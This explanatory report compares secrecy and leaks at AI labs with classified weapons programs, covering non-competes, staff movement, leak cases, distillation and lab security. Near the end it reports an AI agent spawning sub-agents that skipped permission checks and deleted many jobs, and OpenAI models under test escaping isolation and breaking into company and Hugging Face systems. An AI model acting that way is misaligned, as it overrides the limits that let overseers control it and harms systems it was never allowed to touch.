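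None of this proves that secrets travel with the people. The best evidence on that question is *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023), a study of changes in non-compete law in every state between 1991 and 2014. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce, inventors moved less and companies spent more on research, presumably because they were less afraid of losing the results. But patenting, weighted by how often later patents cited the work, fell by 16–18% after an average-sized change.

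To find out why, Johnson and colleagues divided patents into those that cited another American company's work and those that did not. The effect was twice as large on patents that did, as one would expect if employees carry useful knowledge between companies and non-competes slow them down. This evidence is indirect, since a patent citation records knowledge that is already public, and much of what an employee carries may be general skill that the old employer has no right to keep.

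Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, also found that inevitable disclosure reduced innovation, but slower movement of inventors did not seem to be the reason. They thought it more likely that inventors who could not easily change jobs had less reason to impress other employers.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* finds that, in the long run, companies file fewer trade-secret claims after a state bans non-competes, even though employees move more and companies seem to rely more on trade secrets. Lawsuits therefore do not appear to replace non-competes. One possible reason is that companies that constantly hire from each other have little wish to sue each other.

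### Hiring between AI labs in 2025 and 2026

In summer 2025 Meta tried to hire researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple for a new superintelligence unit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself, according to OODA Loop. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would not match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached.

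Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of the people Meta had paid to recruit soon left, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI researcher, co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab and was reportedly returning to OpenAI in summer 2026. She was the fourth co-founder to leave the startup within a year. People who move back and forth like this can carry knowledge in both directions, whether or not they mean to.

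SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured the share of employees still at each lab two years after joining. The annual departure rates in the table assume that people left evenly over the two years. The last column, from the Zeki data that Nolan reported, gives the number of researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one it lost. Its figures are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.

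| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These ratios partly reflect Anthropic's size and growth, because a small company that is hiring quickly takes in many people from its rivals and has few of its own to lose. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's about 97%.

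Fast growth puts a lab's secrets at risk even when few employees leave. A lab that doubles its staff every year may have far more people who know its methods, many of them recent hires who have worked for competitors.

Some researchers leave to start rival labs. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had been at the company for 27 years, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, had already left to start Ineffable Intelligence. Zeki's founder told Nolan that far more people than usual were setting up companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". A team that leaves together can take know-how that no single member has. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company.

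New labs then have trouble keeping these people. Most can't match the cash that OpenAI, Google and Meta pay, and employees may see a startup's shares as riskier, as Fortune (2026) explained after several people left Thinking Machines for OpenAI. Employees may therefore take what they learned at a startup back to a large lab within a year or two.

Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI and that Apple has sued, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. xAI's case failed partly because ordinary interview questions have innocent purposes. Apple's case will be stronger if it can prove its allegation, because an interviewer who asks about a secret project by its codename already knows something that an outsider shouldn't.

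### Google DeepMind's non-competes in Britain

DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts will enforce a non-compete if they find it reasonable. It has reportedly used agreements that keep some staff in Britain from joining a competitor for six to 12 months. A researcher can still use what she knows when she joins a competitor, but her knowledge is older by then. If better methods still halve the computation a model needs to reach the same performance about every eight months, that computation falls by almost two-thirds during a year's absence, so part of what she knew would be out of date.

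DeepMind's non-competes have not obviously helped it compete for staff. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Non-competes may have put some recruits off, as the Michigan lawyer's remark about the hiring sword suggests, but rivals' pay, tighter publication rules and the shift from research to products are at least as likely to be the cause.

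Britain may soon restrict non-competes. On October 9, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation to stop them being a "drag on innovation" (Crane 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). He said some companies had gone "too far" with them (James 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). The Budget later that month gave employers little further detail (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*). If the law resembles California's, DeepMind will lose its main legal way to delay a researcher's move to a competitor.

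### A simple model of how long a secret survives

A rough calculation shows how these departures add up. Suppose *n* people know a secret. Each year a share *m* of them leaves for rivals, and each person who leaves passes the secret on with probability *q*. The chance that a particular person both leaves and passes it on is *m* × *q*, so the chance that this person does not is 1 − *mq*. The secret survives the year only if this is true of all *n* people:

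chance of surviving one year = (1 − *mq*)^*n*

If 100 people know a secret, 15% of them leave for rivals each year, and one in ten of those who leave passes it on, the chance that the secret lasts a year is 0.985^100, or about 22%. A leak is likely even though, on average, only 15 people leave and 1.5 of them talk.

The table shows how the chance changes with the number of people, the share who leave and the length of time. In every row, one in ten of those who leave passes the secret on.

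| People who know | Leave for rivals each year | Survives 3 months | Survives 1 year | Survives 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 69% | 22% | 1% |
| 100 | 12% | 74% | 30% | 3% |
| 20 | 15% | 93% | 74% | 40% |
| 100 | 3% | 93% | 74% | 41% |
| 20 | 3% | 99% | 94% | 84% |

The second row assumes departures fall by a fifth, about as much as they did under non-competes in Michigan. The secret's chance of surviving the year rises only from 22% to 30%, so a method known to 100 people would probably not last long even if California began to enforce non-competes. Cutting either the number of people who know or the share who leave to a fifth of its original level raises the chance to about 74%. A lab can more easily cut the number who know, by compartmentalizing its work, than persuade four-fifths of the people who would have left for rivals to stay.

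The 15% figure is within the range of departure rates above, but not everyone who leaves a lab joins a rival. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If 12% of its staff leave each year and 60% of those join rivals, *m* is about 7%, and a secret known to 100 people has roughly an even chance of lasting the year.

Nobody has measured *q*, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one leaver in 50 passes the secret on, the chance in the first row rises from 22% to 74%. If half do, it falls below 0.1%. The value surely varies with the secret, since a short idea is easier to pass on than a long pipeline of code. The model is therefore useful for comparing protective measures, but not for predicting when a particular method will leak.

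The model also assumes that everyone knows the whole secret, that the lab replaces those who leave, and that people decide independently whether to talk. But friends leave together, and one person's disclosure may make another feel there is nothing left to protect. The model treats the secret as lost once one rival has it, although that rival will usually want to hide it from everyone else.

The biggest omission is that rivals can get the secret without hiring anyone, by stealing it, inferring it from a product or discovering it themselves. If there is a 30% chance each year that a competitor independently finds the same method, the chance that a secret known to 20 people survives the year falls from 74% to 52%. Even if none of the 20 left, the chance would be only 70%. When several labs with similar staff and equipment are working on the same problem, independent discovery may well matter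 more than departures.

### Changing jobs with a security clearance

People with clearances change employers too. An engineer might leave one defense contractor for another and work on a similar aircraft. But her new employer also has government approval to handle classified information, and her new colleagues hold clearances. If she tells them more than their jobs require, she breaks the rules, but the information is still among people whom the government has vetted and can prosecute.

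For classified work, *m* in the model becomes the share of people who leave the cleared system each year, instead of the share who leave for rivals. If 15% of cleared engineers change jobs each year but only a fifth of them move to uncleared work, then *m* is 3%, and a secret known to 100 people has about a 74% chance of surviving the year. The threat of prison should also make those who leave less likely to talk. These numbers are only illustrative, since there seem to be no studies of cleared workers comparable to the Michigan one. Classified programs can also be very large, and a large *n* can cancel out the benefit of a small *m*.

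The advantage would be smaller for AI, at least at first. Most places an AI researcher would want to work are outside the cleared system, and many researchers could not get a clearance. If a lab's staff resembled the respondents to the CSET survey, about 19 of every 100 people who knew a newly classified method would be noncitizens. If the classification order forced all 19 out, they all joined uncleared rivals, and each had a one-in-ten chance of passing the method on, the chance that none of them did would be only 14%. Classification could therefore cause the kind of leak it was meant to prevent, unless the government found a way to keep these people inside the system.

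### Whether it matters if rivals at home find out

Someone who cares mainly about national security might not mind much if a training method moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. Both companies are American, and OpenAI's lost profits are not a public problem. Competition might even improve if good methods spread, as Gilson's argument implies. On this view, movement between labs in San Francisco is weak evidence of whether corporate secrecy works, because the leaks that matter are those to foreign states.

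*q* is surely much lower for foreign states, because a researcher who would happily discuss an idea with new colleagues may be appalled at giving it to a foreign intelligence service. But the two kinds of loss are connected, because every company that learns a method adds people who could leak it and computers that a spy could break into. If each person who knows a method has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of passing it to a foreign state, a method known to 100 people at one lab has a 95% chance of staying out of foreign hands for a year. If it spreads to 100 people at each of four more labs, the chance falls to 78%. The foreign state can also target the lab with the weakest security.

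Labs can also reply that a secret only needs to last until a better method replaces it, which may take only months. The first row of the model gives a 69% chance that a secret lasts three months, which is probably good enough for much of what labs protect. This would explain why labs tolerate so much movement of staff between them, and why DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers lasts only six months.

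Some information stays dangerous for much longer. A practical way to break a widely used cipher has to stay secret until banks, governments and its other users have replaced the cipher, which can take many years. If 100 people at a lab knew such a method and left for rivals at the rate in the first row, the method would have about a 1% chance of staying secret for three years.

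## The leak record of AI labs and of classified weapons programs

Nobody has measured how often people who know a lab's secrets pass them on. The public record of leaks from AI labs covers about four years and perhaps a dozen incidents. The record for weapons programs goes back to the Second World War, when the United States kept the atomic bomb secret from Germany and from most of its own citizens, but the Soviet Union found out about it.

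### Models that outsiders had permission to use

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within days someone posted all of them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Boughedda reported that a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak. That June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how many people Meta had approved and what it had done to stop them from sharing the files. Senator Josh Hawley's office published the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Meta could not recall the weights, but the leak may not have bothered it much, since in July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

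A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked through a customer. In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it scored close to GPT-4 on one test. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported. Mensch commented on the post that its author "might consider attribution", but did not demand the model's removal.

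Anthropic tried much harder to restrict Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release, and gave access to only about 40 companies. On the day it announced the model in April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat also gained access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group guessed the model's online location with help from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They could use the model but did not have its weights.

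According to The Next Web, the group used Mythos for about two weeks before Bloomberg reported it, and gave Bloomberg's reporters a live demonstration. They had apparently not used it for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". With that many people, a leak is likely even if each person poses little risk. For example, if 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does is 78%.

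### Accidents at Anthropic

The public already knew about Mythos because Anthropic had revealed it by mistake. In March 2026 a journalist found that anyone who knew how to query the system behind the company's website could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the system made every upload public unless someone marked it private. One file was a draft announcement of Mythos. Anthropic closed the gap the day the journalist told the company about it, and confirmed that it was testing a model it called "a step change" in performance (Fortune, 2026).

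Five days later, news broke that Anthropic had also published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. It had meant to upload only the finished program to a public software site, but it also uploaded about 500,000 lines of original code. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak did not include the weights of the underlying model. But some of the tool's ability comes from the software around the model, which competitors could now study. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version in February 2025. It blamed human error for both 2026 leaks.

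### Leaks at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, in a report that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI replied that it had fixed the underlying weakness, according to Fox Business's *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024).

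In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, over alleged leaks. The Information reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, but could not establish what either man had leaked. NDTV reported that Aschenbrenner later said he had shown three outside researchers a document about future safety and security measures. He said he had first removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–28.

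Aschenbrenner had also warned board members in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure. If his account is right, he lost his job for a trivial disclosure and for asking for tighter secrecy. Two months after his dismissal, he published a widely read essay on the future of AI, which he then turned into the investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025).

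Other OpenAI insiders have talked to journalists without being identified. Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) draws on an unnamed source and on an internal document that Reuters saw in May 2024. The document described the project's purpose, which was to let models plan ahead and do research on the web, but not how it worked. The source said that the method was applied after a model's initial training and resembled a technique that Stanford researchers had published in 2022. Competitors therefore had a rough idea of the method some months before OpenAI released the first product of this work, a model called o1, in September 2024.

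The table lists these cases and a May 2026 theft of source code from Mistral (OECD, *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, 2026).

| What got out | Who was responsible | How | When the public learned | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Unknown | Posted the files online | Within days | Anyone could run the model |
| OpenAI forum discussions, 2023 | A hacker | Broke into the forum | More than a year later | Alarm among staff; no known use by a rival |
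| Mistral model, 2024 | A customer's employee | Posted the files online | At once | Anyone could run the model |
| OpenAI planning document, 2023 | Aschenbrenner | Shared it with three outsiders | Months later | His dismissal |
| OpenAI's Strawberry project, 2023–24 | Unnamed insiders | Spoke to reporters | Months before release | Rivals learned the aim and some hints |
| Draft announcement of Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic | Left files public | When a journalist found them | Early news of the model |
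| Claude Code source code, 2026 | Anthropic | Uploaded the wrong files | Soon after the upload | Rivals could study the tool |
| Access to Mythos, 2026 | A contractor and online acquaintances | Guessed the model's location | About two weeks later | No known attacks |
| Mistral source code, 2026 | A hacking group, TeamPCP | Exploited contaminated software | When the group offered it for sale | Threat to publish about 450 code repositories |

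### How a rival can copy a model by asking it questions

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without a leak through distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The competitor sends the teacher many prompts on a subject such as fixing software, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. It then adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability that the student assigns to each successive word of the teacher's answer to a prompt. The student learns more from each answer if the teacher's owner also reveals the reasoning the teacher wrote before answering, or the probabilities it gave to each word.

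Labs routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2023 Stanford researchers showed that distilling another company's model could cost less than $600. They trained Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and the result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA did. Later tests showed that such cheap imitations picked up the original model's style more than its knowledge, which may be why serious attempts now use millions of answers.

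Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a single account might look like an ordinary customer. But across all the accounts, the prompts were unusually repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable abilities, such as coding. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns to the three labs mainly through IP addresses and other request metadata. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

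OpenAI has made similar complaints. It told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. The advisory is detailed but gets some dates wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek had copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, though neither had been released by then.

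These figures are allegations by companies and a government with an interest in the matter. SCSP, a Washington think tank, repeats them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* but cautions that one cannot tell from test scores what Chinese engineers copied and what they worked out themselves. The paper also gives the largest count, 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5, 2026, which Anthropic attributes to operators linked to Alibaba.

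Secrecy does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a lab's model, because the lab itself sells those outputs. The rival needs neither a leak from an employee nor a spy. It does not learn the original model's architecture, training data or code, but those secrets are worth less once the rival has a model that does much the same work.

Researchers are working on defenses against distillation. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a model rewrite its reasoning so that the answers stayed correct but a student model trained on it learned much less. They could also plant a signature that later appeared in the student, which helps prove copying but does not undo it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes such defenses as early-stage.

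To solve this problem, a government would have to keep a lab's model off the market, as it does with weapons. Classifying the training methods would not be enough if the lab went on selling the model.

### The Manhattan Project's 1,500 leaks

In March 1944, a Cleveland newspaper printed the name and location of Los Alamos, the secret town where Manhattan Project scientists were designing the first atomic bombs. It named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the director and hinted that his staff were making explosives, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The project is still the usual example of a well-kept secret. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes, with some irony, the wartime head of American censorship, who called it the "best-kept single secret of the war".

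According to the Manhattan Project's official history, declassified in 2014, its security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks of classified information and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Some were hardly leaks. In 1943, several clergymen in the South preached about the "devastating energy" in tiny amounts of uranium 235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

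An employee who talked usually received a reprimand, a reminder about the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again. The official history, written by security officers, gives "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the wish to surprise the enemy as the main reasons people kept quiet. The secrecy of the atom bomb therefore relied heavily on willing acceptance, even though the officers had the Espionage Act on their side. In 1944 the same officers were sure that they had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies, but the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) points out that they were wrong.

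### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, began passing information to the Soviet Union in 1941 while working on the British bomb project, and continued after he moved to Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945 he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans first tested one. American codebreakers identified him in 1949 from wartime Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum for helping a country that was an ally at the time.

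Theodore Hall, a physicist recruited from Harvard at 18, approached Soviet intelligence on his own initiative in October 1944. He later said he had feared what would happen if only the United States had the bomb. Codebreakers found his name in decoded Soviet messages, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. He admitted nothing, and the government could not use the messages in court without revealing that it had broken the code. It never charged him. The public learned of his spying when the government released the messages in the mid-1990s.

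David Greenglass was an Army machinist at Los Alamos. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him, and in 1945 he handed over sketches of parts of the bomb. He shared Rosenberg's politics and also took $500 from a courier. The FBI caught him in June 1950 after the courier confessed.

By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. The list of spies may still be incomplete, since the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes did not publicly identify a fourth at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

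### Manning, Snowden and Schulte

Since 2010, several insiders have given huge collections of classified files to journalists or to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, rather than secretly passing them to a single government as spies do.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent WikiLeaks around 750,000 military and diplomatic documents in early 2010. She wanted Americans to see how their country was fighting its wars. The Army arrested her that May, after she told a stranger online what she had done and he reported her. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied a vast number of files and gave many of them to journalists in 2013 to expose the agency's mass surveillance. He identified himself within days of the first article.

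Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016 and sent them to WikiLeaks. Prosecutors said he acted out of a grudge over a workplace dispute. The CIA did not realize it had lost the tools until WikiLeaks began publishing them almost a year later. The agency admitted in an internal review that if Schulte had given them to a foreign government instead, it might still not have known.

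| Person | What the person disclosed, and to whom | Began | Identified | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Atomic bomb design, to the Soviet Union | 1941 | 1949 | 14 years in prison; served 9 |
| Theodore Hall | Atomic bomb design, to the Soviet Union | 1944 | About 1950 | No charges |
| David Greenglass | Sketches of bomb parts, to the Soviet Union | 1945 | 1950 | 15 years in prison |
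| Chelsea Manning | Military and diplomatic files, to WikiLeaks | 2010 | 2010 | 35 years; released after 7 |
| Edward Snowden | Surveillance files, to journalists | 2013 | 2013 | Charged; lives in Russia |
| Joshua Schulte | Hacking tools, to WikiLeaks | 2016 | 2017 | 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes |

### What leaks, and why

At AI labs, news about plans and unreleased models seems to leak most easily. It can be passed on in a single sentence, journalists want it, and it soon goes out of date. Model weights have leaked only after a company gave them to outsiders, and none of the cases above involved the weights of a leading closed model. Leaks of methods are the hardest to assess. The forum hacker took some methods, but if an engineer describes a training trick to a new employer, nobody else is likely to hear about it.

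State programs have lost things that are much harder to replace, such as bomb designs and working hacking tools. The US government kept the atomic bomb secret from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, which tried hardest to learn about it.

Carelessness is the most common cause of leaks in both records, if careless talk on the Manhattan Project counts as a leak, as Anthropic's misplaced files do. Money motivated the theft from Mistral and probably also Linwei Ding, who took Google's files to start a company. The atomic spies were motivated less by money than by belief in communism or fear of an American nuclear monopoly. No comparable ideological spy has been publicly identified at an AI lab.

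Curiosity and vanity have led people to breach both commercial and military secrecy. The Discord group that gained access to Mythos exists to collect information about unreleased models, and its members showed off their access to reporters. Jack Teixeira, the airman who posted military documents in an online chat group, seems mostly to have wanted to impress his friends.

The records differ most in leaks motivated by conscience. No lab employee has published a mass of internal technical files to expose wrongdoing, as Snowden did. Labs may have had less to expose, or employees may have kept quiet because they held shares. But the employees who have spoken out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, could also make their main point, that the companies were taking too much risk, without any documents. Someone with a similar worry about a classified program often cannot describe it in public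 without revealing something secret. If a government classified the labs' work, some open critics might therefore become leakers.

### Whether the leakers had agreed to secrecy

Much of the leaking has come from people who had agreed to secrecy, which is not what one would expect if consent made people keep secrets. Manning, Snowden and Schulte had all signed the government's agreements. British secrecy law bound Fuchs, who had accepted the job knowing the work was secret. The unnamed people who told Reuters about Strawberry had almost certainly signed OpenAI's standard contract.

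A few people in these cases had not agreed to keep anything secret, including the clergymen, the Cleveland journalist and the hackers. The clergymen did no harm, and hackers break in regardless of what anyone has signed. Formal agreements explain very little about who leaks, because nearly everyone with access to a secret has signed one, whether or not they later talk.

Researchers' willingness to accept secrecy is a better candidate for explaining why secrets hold, but they have to accept keeping the particular secret from the particular audience. Hall and Fuchs objected to keeping the bomb from the Soviet Union, then an American ally, but would hardly have given it to Germany. Snowden worked in intelligence for years before turning against it over mass surveillance, not secrecy in general. Aschenbrenner's employer accused him of leaking, though he wanted it to guard its secrets more closely.

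Researchers who accept a lab's secrecy today may do so because they agree with its aims, or because nothing they have learned has troubled them yet. The case of the atomic spies is a warning against relying on either reason. Patriotism kept tens of thousands of their colleagues quiet, but it did not stop a few people who had another loyalty and knew the most valuable secrets.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

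These cases don't show whether the state or the labs leak more, because nobody knows how many people and secrets the leaks should be measured against.

The Manhattan Project's workforce figures allow a rough estimate of its leak rate. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the workforce at nearly 129,000 at its peak, or about 12 recorded leaks per 1,000 people. Because of staff turnover, the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that close to half a million people worked on the project at some point, which lowers the rate to about 3 per 1,000. At these rates, a lab with 5,000 employees would have between 15 and 60 cases over a similar period. No lab has published such a count, and any count would depend on how thoroughly the lab had looked for leaks, since the wartime investigators followed up even sermons.

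Outsiders have little other evidence of how well AI labs protect their secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most third-party assessments of AI companies rely on public information, and that developers can influence what the remaining assessments cover and publish. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check the companies' claims about security, including protection against theft.

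Companies also choose what to reveal. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the forum intrusion for more than a year. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. But labs have good reason to publicize distillation by Chinese competitors. Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls on chips, and critics quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* suspect that the leading labs want rules that would hold back companies whose models anyone can download. Governments, too, keep leaks secret when it suits them, as Hall's case shows.

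The delay in detecting spies distorts this comparison the most. Leaks to the press are public immediately, while spying may take years to discover. Officials took between five and eight years to identify the three atomic spies. If it took as long to find a spy who joined OpenAI in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, that person would be identified between late 2027 and late 2030. So the fact that no spy like Fuchs has been found at an AI lab as of 2026 is almost no evidence that there isn't one.

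### What can still be compared

AI labs and classified government programs both lose secrets through outsiders who have been given access. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic each restricted a model to selected outsiders, and each lost control of it within days or through a single customer or contractor. Edward Snowden was also a contractor, as was Harold Martin, who took files home for two decades. The pattern is visible without knowing the overall leak rate, because it is clear how each secret got out. It counts against any plan, public or private, to keep a capability secret while giving thousands of people access to it.

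Secrecy can also be compared by how long rivals take to catch up, which outsiders can often see even if nobody admits how the rival did it. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled o1, but DeepSeek may also have found much of the method independently.

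The Soviet Union had the bomb's design before the first American test but still had to produce the plutonium, whereas DeepSeek already had chips and experienced engineers. The longer delay for the bomb therefore does not show that the state kept its secret better. A government that classified an AI method could expect a delay of years only if its rivals lacked the computing power to use what they learned.

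## Whether labs can reach state-grade security on their own

Frontier labs have tightened their security a great deal since 2024, but none claims that it could stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Their security was weak in 2024, when Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, questioned insiders at the leading labs in coordination with the State Department. It found that some lab staff worked on their laptops at Starbucks (Washington Times, 2024). A security official at one lab had reportedly ruled out Chinese theft because no Chinese model had matched the lab's own, even though a spy would be unlikely to make the results of a theft public.

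### What the labs have changed

OpenAI restricts its secret projects through "information tenting", which it was already using in 2024. Employees need specific approval to see a tented project or discuss it with the people working on it. In 2025, after accusing DeepSeek of copying its models, the company tightened its security further. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection. The company also began checking fingerprints at the entrances to sensitive areas. OpenAI said no particular incident had prompted the changes.

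According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Rules that hide a method from spies also hide it from colleagues who might have improved it. Tenting also did not stop every leak. OpenAI applied it to Strawberry, but insiders described that project to Reuters before its release.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta's superintelligence researchers work in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its employees. It told investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs, and that foreign states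 might pressure staff after they join.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten measures that protect its model weights. For example, a second employee must approve any request for access, and people with special privileges must log in again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. If the limit were 10 megabytes per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take more than two days, which would give the company time to notice. The limit would not stop someone from leaking a training method that can be explained in three sentences.

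In its published safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything" by January 2027, meaning that it would keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models.

Anthropic has not yet reached state-grade security. A commentary on the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an employee whose AI use was not being logged. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the missing jobs.

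OpenAI has had a worse failure. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. If a lab's own models can cross its internal barriers, a skilled intruder probably can too.

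### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Each level describes the attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a modest effort | A few weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime group, or an insider | 10 experts, several months and $1 million |
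| 4 | A leading state hacking service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The same service on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

An operation of the last kind would combine hacking with other methods. AI Frontiers describes how a state could try to break into the network while its spies recruited employees and its engineers tampered with hardware before delivery. Other specialists might measure a data center's power use for clues about the model inside.

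On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026) puts both companies below level 3 in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without seeing the company's internal systems.

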